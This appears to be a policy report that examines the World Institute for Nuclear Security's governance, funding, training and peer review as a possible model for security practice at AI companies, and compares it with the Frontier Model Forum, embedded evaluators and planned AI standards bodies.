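# The World Institute for Nuclear Security as a model for security practice at AI companies

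## What WINS is, who founded it and who pays for it

The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) is a non-governmental organisation in Vienna that helps the people who guard nuclear and other radioactive material learn from one another. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 17 staff, who run workshops, publish guides, review the security of individual organisations and certify security professionals. Sites and individuals deal with WINS voluntarily; it is not a regulator.

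Companies that build advanced AI must protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. They must also limit what their staff and contractors can access, and keep models under test inside the test environment, since a capable model with network access can act on other people's computers. WINS tries to spread security culture among nuclear sites. Whether a similar body could do the same among AI companies depends partly on its methods and partly on what kind of body it is, above all on who controls it and who pays for it.

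Nuclear security means protecting nuclear and other radioactive material and facilities against theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts, whereas nuclear safety means protecting against accidents. A corroded pipe is a safety problem, while a technician who sells a key card is a security problem. The two overlap, because sabotage and a pump failure can cause the same release of radiation. But security lessons are riskier to share, because publishing a gap in a fence may show an intruder where to get in, while publishing the cause of an accident makes the next one less likely.

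Security culture is the shared beliefs, habits and management behaviour that decide whether people in an organisation take security seriously in daily work. A site with excellent locks still has a poor security culture if staff prop the doors open and managers ignore it. When WINS was founded, US Energy Secretary Bodman (2008) expected it to help establish a "safeguards and security culture" (*World Institute for Nuclear Security Launch*).

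### The founding

The idea for WINS came from Charles Curtis, then president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington charity that works to reduce the risks from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He raised it in 2005 at a conference of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, a professional society. World Nuclear News' *WINS for security cooperation*, written shortly before the launch, traces the initiative back to the attacks of 11 September 2001. NTI, the Institute and the US Department of Energy then planned WINS for three years, according to WINS's *The Journey So Far*, a review of its first six years. An international working group and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that issues nuclear security guidance to states, also took part. The founders launched WINS on 29 September 2008 in Vienna, at the IAEA's General Conference.

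Most of the starting money came from two American sources. According to NTI's *WINS is Launched in Vienna*, the charity committed $3 million from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, and the US Department of Energy matched it. Norway added $100,000 so that security professionals from developing countries could attend. WINS also lists Canada among the governments that gave foundation grants. The founders expected the nuclear industry to contribute too, but no company appears among the first donors.

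WINS's founders argued for acting early because the nuclear industry had twice organised itself only after a catastrophe. US companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operators (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and operators worldwide set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators after Chernobyl. Both bodies deal with safety rather than security, but Nuclear Engineering International reported when WINS launched that they had inspired it. *Agency founded to shore up nuclear security* (Heinrich, 2008), a Reuters story on the launch, quoted Curtis as saying, "We can't afford to wait for a security Chernobyl before we act." Sam Nunn, the former US senator who co-chaired NTI, argued that acting was in operators' own interest, because a terrorist nuclear attack anywhere would damage the whole nuclear community, wherever the material came from.

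That argument is sound within limits, but companies that accept it must pay for protection against something that has not happened to them. INPO's founders could cite an accident that had wrecked a reactor. The lack of a comparable security disaster may help explain why a charity and governments paid for WINS at the start.

There was also the practical objection that people who guard plutonium are not supposed to discuss how they do it. Roger Howsley, who became the first executive director after 27 years at British Nuclear Fuels, answered it before the launch. He told World Nuclear News that security managers at different sites protect the same kinds of material in the same types of building, and that their main task everywhere is to deny unauthorised access. They can therefore compare management strategies and ways of working without describing the fences and alarms at any one site. Howsley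 added that they had fewer chances to meet their peers, and fewer opportunities for professional development, than their colleagues in safety.

### The division of labour with the IAEA

WINS and the IAEA are both based in Vienna and both work on nuclear security, but WINS's founders promised that it would not duplicate the IAEA's work. WINS says that it covers only security, while the IAEA covers the whole nuclear field, including safety and safeguards (the checks that states are not diverting material to weapons). It also says that it deals with practitioners, while the IAEA deals with its member states. The practitioners are mainly operators, the companies and laboratories licensed to run a facility and responsible for its security. They also include regulators, transporters, suppliers and users of radioactive sources outside the nuclear industry.

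The IAEA issues guidance, states turn it into law and licence conditions, and WINS helps the people who have to carry it out. The *Articles of Association 2022* (2024) describes WINS's role as "complementary" to the IAEA's mandate and based on existing international norms for nuclear security. WINS could therefore start from a framework that states had already accepted instead of negotiating one. The articles also commit WINS to neutrality on the promotion of nuclear energy.

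WINS and the IAEA are legally independent but have close ties. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general in 2008, endorsed the launch of WINS, arguing that nuclear security depends on the full support of operators. WINS later became an official observer at the IAEA General Conference, according to the *Governing Statute of the World Institute for Nuclear Security* (2018). Pierre Legoux and Rhonda Evans, who now direct much of WINS's programme, both worked on nuclear security at the IAEA first, according to the biographies WINS publishes.

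### Whether the nuclear industry leads WINS

Although WINS's articles call for "a particular focus on industry and end users", the evidence on membership and control suggests that WINS serves the industry without answering to it. In this it appears to differ from INPO, an industry body that served as a model for WINS.

In 2008 Nunn said his goal was for every institution responsible for nuclear and radioactive material to join, but WINS has become mainly a network of individuals. It had 550 members at the end of 2010 and, by its own count, 10,406 in 169 countries at the end of 2025. Membership and most of its benefits are free. Staff check each applicant's credentials in two stages, and members accept a code of conduct requiring them to keep sensitive information private. Members include police officers, academics and students as well as plant security managers. No category of employer accounted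 for more than 17.0% of members in 2025, so industry and end users together supplied about a sixth at most. Nigeria, which has no nuclear power station, provided more new members that year than any other country (184, against 173 from the United Kingdom). The membership total is good evidence of reach, but it does not show how many of the world's nuclear operators take part.

Most of these members have no say in how WINS is run. Signing up on the website makes someone a member of the "WINS network" but not, in law, of the association. Under the articles, the association has voting members and participating members, and the board decides "in its sole und unlimited discretion" who belongs to which group. The voting members have one vote each and elect the board for a two-year term, so the board decides who can elect it. However, the voting members can dismiss the board at any time, and any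 two of them can request an extraordinary assembly. A company can hold a vote only if the board grants it one, and neither running a nuclear plant nor giving WINS money entitles it to one.

The 2025 report lists five board members. John Barrett, the chair, is a retired Canadian ambassador who also headed the Canadian Nuclear Association, a trade body. Mary Alice Hayward, the vice-chair, was a deputy director general of the IAEA and before that a vice president at AREVA, the nuclear company. Piet de Klerk is a retired Dutch diplomat. The other two work at nuclear companies. Chris Chater is chief technical officer of Urenco, which enriches uranium, and Kathleen Heppell-Masys is a vice-president of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state corporation. The industry's share of the board has changed little since the end of 2010, when people from AREVA and the Canadian operator Bruce Power held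 two of the five seats.

Industry is better represented at WINS events than among its members. In 2025 industry and end users made up 29% of 713 participants, just behind regulators and their technical support organisations at 30%. In 2024 industry and end users made up 19% of 1,447, according to WINS's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Their share rose even though their number fell from roughly 275 to roughly 207, because attendance by other groups fell more. Total attendance halved, mostly because webinars drew 419 people instead of 987.

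Industry is one of WINS's main audiences and has a substantial voice on its board, but "industry-led" is the wrong label. "Independent, with industry participation" would be more accurate, and the accounts support that description.

### Who pays

WINS reports its income in two lines. The larger, "income from delivered programme", is money for particular projects, and the smaller is "corporate donations and other income". The 2025 report labels its income table "2024", but the 2024 report gives different figures for that year, so the label is probably a mistake and the figures are for 2025. The 2024 figures are from before the audit, and the 2016 figures come from WINS's *Annual Report* (2017).

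| Year | Total income | Corporate donations and other income | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | €3,338,628 | €166,785 | 5.0% |
| 2024 | €4,049,078 | €472,923 | 11.7% |
| 2025 | €3,908,356 | €370,087 | 9.5% |

The smaller line is only a rough guide to what nuclear companies pay. It includes income that is not corporate, and the larger line may include some company money, because WINS also sells training and carries out reviews under commercial contract. Even so, companies are clearly not the main source of funds. WINS said its funding in 2011–2013 came "predominantly from governments", and public grant records suggest this is still true.

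The United States remains a large donor. HigherGov's *DENA0004059*, a commercial copy of federal grant data, shows an award of $5.06 million from the National Nuclear Security Administration, a branch of the Department of Energy, for October 2022 to June 2027. The award began at $1.25 million and grew through amendments. Spread evenly, it comes to about $1.1 million a year, or roughly a quarter of WINS's income in 2025. The total US share may be higher, because other American agencies may also be paying, as the State Department did in WINS's early years.

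Canada pays on a similar scale. Global Affairs Canada's project record, *Nuclear security training to nuclear authorities*, lists C$4.5 million between December 2023 and March 2027, or about C$1.4 million a year. A second agreement, Global Affairs Canada's *Nuclear security training in Southeast Asia*, adds C$2.0 million between February 2026 and August 2028. If WINS receives both sums evenly, Canada is paying more than the known American grant while the two agreements overlap. Norway is funding a project on regional cooperation in West Africa, and Sweden's radiation safety authority has paid for scholarships for young Ukrainians. The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and New Zealand were donors around 2014, when WINS announced a round of awards, but may not be now. The MacArthur Foundation gave $400,000 in 2017 and another $100,000 for general operations in 2018.

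General support of that kind is scarce. At the end of 2025 WINS held about €2.7 million that donors had tied to particular projects and only about €250,000 that it could spend on its own development. Canada's larger agreement, for example, calls for training in Latin America, South Africa and South-East Asia, materials in Spanish, and a target that 40% of the people certified be women or people of diverse gender identities. These are reasonable aims for a government programme against weapons threats, but a large reactor operator would not necessarily pay for them. They help to explain why so much of WINS's work takes place in countries with small nuclear sectors.

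Public money also lets WINS admit a radiation safety officer in Zambia on the same terms as a security director at a large utility, with no fee for either. But it makes WINS dependent on a few foreign and energy ministries, any of which may change its priorities.

WINS has been trying to involve companies more closely. In WINS's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), its executive director, Lars van Dassen, said it intended to "broaden and deepen" engagement with the nuclear industry, and the 2025 report lists a new Corporate Membership Programme as a fifth area of work. WINS had already welcomed the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation and its subsidiary Nawah as lifetime corporate members in 2017. According to WINS's *Our Members*, the current offer is open to operators, vendors, suppliers, law firms and insurers. Companies that join may display a logo, buy certification packages at a discount, attend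 forums closed to other members and help write best practice publications, but the listed benefits do not include a vote.

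## How WINS spreads security practice, and what is known of its effect

WINS developed its method in its first year. It brings practitioners to a workshop, drafts a guide from their discussion, publishes the guide on its website and revises it as members comment. It then turns the material into courses that end in an examination. The original plan was for accredited training centres in different regions to eventually teach those courses.

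WINS held its first workshop in Cumbria, in north-west England, in May 2009 and published its first guide, *Nuclear Security Culture*, that September. By the end of 2010 it had 12 guides, each with a questionnaire that readers use to rate their own organisation on a scale from "Ineffective" to "World Class". As with any self-assessment, an accurate rating depends on the respondent knowing about problems, such as staff propping doors open, and admitting them. But the questionnaire is inexpensive to use, and nobody outside the site has to see the answers.

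WINS revised its whole series of guides in 2024, including the one on security culture, and linked the advice, the questions and the scale more closely so that readers could act on a poor score. That November it held a workshop on security culture in Jakarta with Indonesia's National Research and Innovation Agency. Participants went through ways to assess staff awareness and respond to the results, and they visited a research reactor and an irradiation plant. Security culture is also a theme throughout WINS's introductory course, which began in 2014 by teaching that security is a job for the whole organisation and part of managing its risks.

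WINS held 17 events in 2025, but only 194 people attended a workshop or roundtable, fewer than half the number who watched webinars. Webinars can pass on advice, but they give people from different sites less chance to exchange experience, which WINS was founded to help them do. The guides can reach more people, and WINS has published them in up to ten languages, but its 2025 report lists only 1,898 downloads of its publications, fewer than one for every five members.

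### How members talk without giving secrets away

WINS's code of conduct, as WINS summarises it, requires members to treat sensitive information from other members as private and to get consent before passing it on. They may use it only for its intended purpose, so they may not collect contacts at a workshop and then try to sell them security equipment. Members who share something sensitive should state what needs protection, for how long, who may see it and how to handle it. WINS can expel anyone who breaks the code.

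Expulsion from a free network is a mild penalty. Secrecy laws, employment contracts and concern for one's reputation in a small profession probably deter people more. The code is therefore most useful for things that are awkward rather than secret, such as a guard force that managers ignore or a vetting process that takes too long. WINS also says it never acquires, stores or shares sensitive information about its members. It therefore has no central file of weaknesses for someone to steal, but it also cannot search such a file for the mistakes that sites keep making.

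Plays also let people discuss failures, and argue about who was at fault, without describing their own site or defending their employer. Since 2010 WINS has worked with AKT Productions, a British company that writes plays for workplace training. During an IAEA conference in Vienna in July 2013, WINS invited delegates to a 90-minute play called *Critical Thinking*, subtitled "Safety and security are our number one priority". The play moved from a control room to a board room and then to a meeting with a minister. AKT's scripts show how biases and attitudes lead people, from front-line staff up to government, to misread one another and make bad decisions. For example, a manager may take the guards' silence as a sign that all is well, when they have stopped complaining because nobody answered.

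Exercises with invented scenarios work in a similar way. At a workshop in Mexico in 2025, 29 participants from six countries played outside evaluators assessing a facility's cybersecurity. In Bogotá in 2024, women from across Latin America worked through how to transport a microreactor (a very small nuclear reactor) securely.

### Peer review

In a peer review, experienced outsiders assess an organisation instead of leaving it to assess itself with a guide. In September 2012 Atomic Energy of Canada Limited invited WINS to review Chalk River Laboratories, its research site in Ontario. The reviewers interviewed a wide range of employees over five days. WINS then gave management a report on how to improve the site's security culture and the way it ran its security programme.

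Interviews can reveal habits and attitudes that a physical inspection would miss. If guards and their managers describe different procedures, the reviewers have found a problem that might otherwise have gone unreported. But WINS's account of Chalk River ends with the delivery of the report and does not describe the recommendations or what the company did about them.

WINS now sells reviews. Hosts can ask for a review of one area, such as security culture or cybersecurity. The results are confidential and belong only to the host. These terms make it easier for a company to invite reviewers and for its staff to speak frankly. But other sites learn little from the review, and outsiders cannot check whether the host fixed anything.

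The service also appears to be small. WINS completed one such project in 2024, for a large nuclear operator, and its 2025 report gives no number. Governments can ask the IAEA for a different kind of review, which examines a country's security regime and can include visits to facilities. According to NTI's *Revitalize Nuclear Security Confidence Building* (2023), the IAEA carried out none of these reviews in 2020, because of the pandemic, one in 2022, and never more than six in any year.

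Nuclear Engineering International has quoted an argument for going much further and giving security the kind of corporate peer review that safety has had for years, because nobody can call a nuclear plant safe without checking that its security works. The argument is persuasive, but WINS cannot make operators accept reviews, and an operator that suspects its security is poor can choose not to invite reviewers.

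### The WINS Academy

WINS launched its Academy in March 2014 to train and certify individuals. The certification examination tests the individual, not the security of the site where that person works.

At first, students took a foundation module and then one elective for their role, such as regulator, executive or scientist, before sitting an examination. WINS has since separated the courses, and by 2024 it offered ten specialisations. Students work through about 40 hours of material at their own pace, according to WINS's *Why Certify?*, and an independent supervisor watches the examination. WINS awards two credentials, Certified Nuclear Security fundamentals Professional (CNSfP) and Certified Nuclear Security specialised Professional (CNSsP). Holders must renew them every five years, rather than every three as was originally required.

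Governments have backed the Academy in two statements that the IAEA circulated to its member states, though circulation does not make the statements IAEA rules.

The earlier statement, INFCIRC/869, came out of the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague. The 35 states that signed it made up almost two-thirds of those at the summit, according to World Nuclear News' *Continuous improvement for nuclear security*. The Netherlands had the IAEA circulate it that October, and Switzerland joined in 2020, as IAEA's *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014) records. The signatories committed themselves to four things:

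- subscribing to the IAEA's fundamental principles of nuclear security
- meeting the intent of its more detailed recommendations
- assessing themselves, hosting peer reviews and acting on the results
- ensuring that the people accountable for nuclear security are "demonstrably competent"

The fourth commitment gives the Academy its political support but does not oblige anyone to use the Academy. NTI's *Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence* distinguishes the four commitments from 14 optional actions, which include WINS's guides and training. A state can meet the fourth commitment with its own training programme.

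In the IAEA's *Joint Statement on Certified Training for Nuclear Security Management* (INFCIRC/901, December 2016), Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and nine other countries committed to supporting the Academy's expansion through advocacy, help with peer review, contributions or other means. They did not commit to making certification compulsory.

Without compulsion, the Academy has grown slowly. In March 2015 WINS aimed to have 1,000 people enrolled by the end of that year. The joint statement, which leaders first issued at the 2016 summit in Washington, gives the total as 560. WINS reported these figures for 2025:

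| Measure | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Examinations scheduled | 546 |
| Certifications awarded | 326 |
| Scholarships distributed | 343 |
| Full courses purchased | 96 |
| Alumni at the end of the year | 1,457 |

The numbers of examinations and certifications do not give a pass rate, because some candidates may have postponed or missed their examination. WINS gave out more than three scholarships for every course that someone bought, so most of the demand seems to depend on donors. Employers would presumably pay for the certificate if they considered it essential.

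The number of alumni grew by 19% in 2025 but remains small compared with the workforce. When the Academy opened, Nuclear Engineering International reported WINS's estimate that more than 200,000 people worldwide were responsible for the security of nuclear and radioactive material. The alumni equal about 0.7% of that number. WINS also estimated that the world needed about 20,000 newly trained professionals a year, about 60 times the number it certified in 2025. Both estimates are old, and WINS had a reason to make the need look large. Even if the workforce were only 40,000, the alumni would equal less than 4% of it.

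Certification seems to help some of the people who earn it. In 2016 WINS surveyed its certified professionals, received 192 responses, and published the results in its *Certified Nuclear Security Professional (CNSP) Career Report*. Half said they had taken on significantly more responsibility since becoming certified, and 13% had received a promotion or a pay rise. Only 8% gave an employer's requirement as a reason for seeking certification, while 57% mentioned a discount or scholarship. These answers come from people who had chosen to take the course and passed it. The report is also inconsistent in places, giving the share who said certification made them more efficient at work as 83% on one page and 70% on another.

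### Evidence that sites are more secure

WINS's main evidence of its wider effect comes from surveys of its members. The share of respondents who said they had changed their approach to security because of WINS rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 91.8% in 2014, but WINS did not say how many people answered. In the nearest equivalent from WINS's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), 72% of members agreed that WINS helps them modify their approach to threats and risks. The questions differ, so the lower figure may not reflect a real decline.

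The published results for 2025 do not cover changes in practice. Respondents gave an average score of 4.1 out of 5 to the statement that WINS had strengthened their competence and professionalism, down from 4.3 in 2024. Between 74% and 85% agreed with each of four favourable statements about its events and publications. About 650 people replied, or 6% of the membership, compared with nearly 800 the year before, when WINS had fewer members. People who found WINS useful are probably more likely to answer its surveys, so the other members may well be less enthusiastic.

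Even if every member replied, the surveys would not show that sites had become harder to attack. Respondents can say they have changed their approach whether they rewrote a training slide or rebuilt a vetting system. They are also judging their own work, and may credit WINS with changes that a regulator was about to demand anyway. The surveys have no comparison group of similar sites without WINS involvement.

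Serious attacks are too rare for their number to show whether WINS improves security. Practical tests, in which people playing intruders or dishonest employees try to get at the material, would provide better evidence. Researchers could compare a site's results before and after it used a guide or hosted a review, and compare both with results from sites that did neither. Operators have good reasons not to publish such results in detail, but a trusted body could release totals without naming sites.

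No independent evaluation of this kind appears to be public. Deloitte audits WINS's accounts, and other auditors check its quality management and training against international standards. WINS's board also cites donors' positive reviews of how WINS used their money. These checks are good evidence that WINS is well run, but a well-run training body may still have little effect on the sites where its students work.

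NTI, which helped to found WINS, scores countries on nuclear security. *Strengthen Security Culture, Mitigate Insider Threats*, part of NTI's 2023 index, found that the median security culture score for countries with weapons-usable material had not improved since 2020. Belgium was the only one of these countries to raise its score, which it did by referring to security culture in its regulations or annual report and by requiring nuclear facilities to assess their culture. The index scores what countries require and publish rather than how guards and managers behave, so it does not test WINS's effect. But it suggests that 11 years of guides and workshops had not made such requirements universal by 2020, and that few governments added them in the next three years.

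The most specific sign of influence comes from Mapanza Welly Sikananu of Zambia's Radiation Protection Authority, who told WINS that its guides had "directly informed" updates to the country's draft nuclear security regulations. WINS chose to print this testimonial, and the draft is not yet law, but someone could check the claim by comparing the draft with the guides. If Zambia adopts the regulations, WINS's voluntary advice will have helped shape rules that operators must follow.

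In March 2015, WINS published ten objectives for 2020. Most concerned the whole industry, so WINS could contribute to them but not achieve them alone. Five can be compared, at least roughly, with what happened.

Peer review is the clearest disappointment. WINS wanted operators in some countries to have an established and growing programme for reviewing one another's security management, but it wrote in its 2024 report that "very few avenues exist" for such reviews.

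WINS also wanted regulators to increasingly require certification for important security posts. About 18 months after the Academy's launch, Battistella, Johnson and Howsley, three of its staff, predicted that certification would become the norm within five to ten years. That period has passed or nearly passed, and WINS's 2025 report names no country that requires its certificate. The report also does not mention a joint certification programme with the IAEA, another of WINS's objectives.

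The record on the other two aims is better. WINS wanted an industry forum to carry out the commitments that nuclear companies had made at their summits. The Cyber Nuclear Forum is a narrower body, in which cybersecurity specialists from nuclear facilities exchange information. NTI hosted it from 2019 and handed it to WINS in 2024. More than 30 experts attended its meeting in Amsterdam in autumn 2025. WINS also hoped for better workshops and guides across the field. It has continued to hold professionally run events and has revised its own guides, but this does not show that other organisations have raised their standards.

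The remaining five objectives were for more organisations to report publicly on how they oversee security, treat security as a strategic matter, and test whether their security works; for safety and security to grow closer together; and for sites to integrate cybersecurity with physical protection. WINS does not appear to have published a measure of progress on any of them. Wider testing would have been especially useful because it could have shown whether sites that use WINS's guides and reviews are better protected than those that do not.

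## What AI companies already share through the Frontier Model Forum and similar bodies

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that large AI developers fund and control, is the closest thing AI companies have to WINS. Its members warn one another about attacks on their models, and it publishes advice on safety and security. The FMF handles more sensitive material than WINS, but it does much less to examine how its members behave or to train their staff.

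Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the FMF's executive director gave to a US House subcommittee in June, lists the same six members. The FMF's *Our mission* sets out three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The FMF concentrates on severe risks to the public, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

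The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is industry-led, unlike WINS. Its member companies have representatives on its operating board and fund its work through fees. It has the US tax status of a business association but has a policy against lobbying. The FMF's *Our purpose* (2023) also promised an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds, but the FMF's current description of its governance mentions only the operating board and the executive director.

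To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum defines these as general-purpose models that outperform all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. Members must also commit to paying the Forum for at least three years. The Forum's *Membership* also requires published guidelines on managing risk, support for outside evaluations, and a review process that can delay or stop a model's release. These requirements are serious, but they concern model safety and do not cover how a company vets its staff or guards its model weights. *Membership* does not mention any further check once a company has joined.

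### The information-sharing agreement

The six companies compete for customers and researchers, so they needed rules before they could exchange anything sensitive. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, explains how it works. Members may share information in three categories:

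- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a frontier model. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer has tried to block, and data poisoning, which means tampering with the material a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. A company might describe who the attackers are, how they work, or what traces they leave.
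- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The threats category is the closest to nuclear security. A group that tries to steal one company's weights may well try another's, and an early warning could let the second company block the same route. The agreement could arguably also cover ordinary lapses, such as an engineer keeping access to weights after changing jobs. But the FMF gives only technical examples, none of them about the management habits that WINS's members discuss.

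The agreement also limits what a company may do with the information it receives. The brief lists nine permitted uses:

- detecting threats and gathering intelligence on them
- making models safer during development
- preparing for incidents
- evaluating models
- strengthening safeguards
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies
- monitoring for misuse or unauthorised access
- finding and fixing weaknesses in the company's own systems

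All nine permitted uses must serve safety or security. A company that receives a collection of jailbreaks may use it to generate training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to make its product more attractive to customers. This limit is harder to enforce for information about capabilities of concern, because learning what a rival's model can do is commercially useful even to a company that asked for safety reasons. The FMF has not published how it checks that members keep to the permitted uses.

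The FMF says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree on or tell one another. Companies evidently still want more certainty, as Meserole's testimony asked for clear guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public can obtain information that companies volunteer to the government.

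In February 2026 the FMF reported that members had used the agreement to exchange information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the exchange to develop advice and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity, according to its *Progress Update*. In May it called the first year's results "promising" and said sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

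Neither report gives any figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members sent, whether all six contributed, how quickly a warning reached the others, or how many flaws members fixed as a result. They have to take the FMF's word that the exchange it runs works. The FMF could publish these figures without revealing any jailbreaks.

The FMF keeps the exchange separate from legally required reports. It takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to slides it presented at a workshop of the US standards institute NIST under the same title as the May brief. The brief argues that companies would share less if every disclosure could trigger a duty to tell a regulator, and that near misses and early warnings are better suited to voluntary channels. That is a good reason for confidentiality, and WINS's members rely on similar assurances. But confidentiality also means that a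 regulator could know nothing about a weakness that several companies had discussed.

Only FMF members can take part in the exchange for now. The FMF plans to try it with other frontier AI companies, and later perhaps with governments. Wider sharing is needed because developers outside the group can hold weights that are just as worth stealing.

### What the FMF publishes

The FMF's public advice is broader than its private exchange. Its first guide to protecting AI companies, *Foundational Security Practices*, appeared in July 2024. Most of the guide's recommendations came from ordinary cybersecurity, such as encrypting model weights, giving each person only the access their job requires, and requiring at least two administrators for critical operations. To address insider threats, it recommends monitoring for unusual behaviour and training staff about the risk so that colleagues hold one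 another accountable.

That last recommendation is close to security culture, but the brief gives it only one line. The brief does not explain how a company could find out whether its staff ignore the rules or its managers discourage complaints. It recommends regular assessments and independent audits but, unlike WINS's guides, does not include a questionnaire or rating scale. The FMF based the brief on its members' published material and discussions with their security experts, and described it as a starting point that might not suit every company.

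The Frontier Model Forum meant its 2024 brief to open a series on securing frontier AI, but most of its later work has covered other subjects. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026. Judging by their titles, only two of the later briefs are mainly about protecting models and systems from attack. One covers adversarial distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on a stronger model's answers to copy its abilities. The other, from June 2026, covers security practices for AI agents. Most of the rest cover testing models for dangerous abilities and responding to the results.

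The risk frameworks that members publish have the same emphasis. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks set capability thresholds at which a model needs extra safeguards. They are valuable, but a company can test very well whether its model could hack a bank and still be careless about who can copy the model.

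In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how wide its scope is, and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. Anthropic had earlier published a draft of its own jailbreak scale, developed with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software.

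A common scale would make the private exchange more useful, because a company that receives a warning could see at once how urgent the sender thinks it is. It would also help the FMF publish yearly counts by severity. But unlike WINS's scale, which rates organisations, it would rate flaws in models.

### How the FMF compares with WINS

The Frontier Model Forum's website lists two initiatives, a research fund and the information-sharing agreement, and five workstreams: biology, cyber, nuclear, AI security and frontier frameworks. The Forum does not include peer review of members, assessment of security culture or certification of staff in these lists, its publications or its membership criteria. Members may do some of this internally, and the Forum encourages outside evaluation, but it does not appear to offer any of the three itself.

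| Function | WINS | FMF |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10,406 individuals in 169 countries at the end of 2025; membership is free | Six large AI companies, which pay fees |
| What members share | Experience of managing security, without details of their own sites | Model vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern |
| Guides | Best practice guides on nuclear security | Public briefs and reports, mostly on the risks of models |
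| Self-assessment | A questionnaire and rating scale in each guide | Advice to carry out assessments, but no questionnaire or scale |
| Peer review | Voluntary, paid and confidential; one completed in 2024 | None listed |
| Certification of staff | 326 certifications awarded in 2025 | None listed |
| Sanctions | Expulsion for breaking the code of conduct | None stated in the membership criteria |

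The FMF is better suited than WINS to sharing warnings, which is WINS's weakest area. All FMF members are organisations that hold frontier models, and they can act on a warning the same day. WINS enrols individuals and holds no sensitive information to pass on.

WINS is better than the FMF at reaching the people who do security work, including those at small sites. A security manager at a small AI company can read the FMF's briefs but cannot take part in its information exchange. Even at member companies, the agreement mainly connects the teams who build technical fixes. It offers little to a manager who wants to know why researchers keep finding ways around the access rules.

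### Assessors who work inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, two AI companies have begun letting outsiders examine them from the inside. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. The six received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

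Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Evaluators must have the expertise to test frontier models, and they may not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

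Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. The first major test of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

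A WINS peer review stays private to its host, whereas METR's readers get the verdict and a description of what is missing. That is much better for accountability, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and other companies learn little about how Anthropic works.

OpenAI followed in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Because METR works at both companies, its staff could notice that both make the same mistake, but confidentiality may prevent them from telling either company where else they have seen it.

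These arrangements are not yet a substitute for reviews of security culture. METR's November assessment covered the pace of research, not how well Anthropic guards its weights. Still, assessors who spend months in an office with an employee's access are well placed to see whether staff follow the rules, probably better placed than WINS's reviewers were during their five days at Chalk River. They also add to the insider risk, because each assessor has an account that an attacker could steal.

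Whether the practice spreads may depend on governments. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, goes further and proposes making embedded evaluators part of US law.

### Plans for shared standards

Other projects aim to define good practice and establish who is qualified to check it. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, offered to develop best practice with developers. This is similar to what WINS does through its workshops and guides, except that a government runs it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, which will turn international standards into detailed criteria that outside assessors can apply to models, infrastructure and applications.

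The most ambitious plan is for a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have announced a launch.

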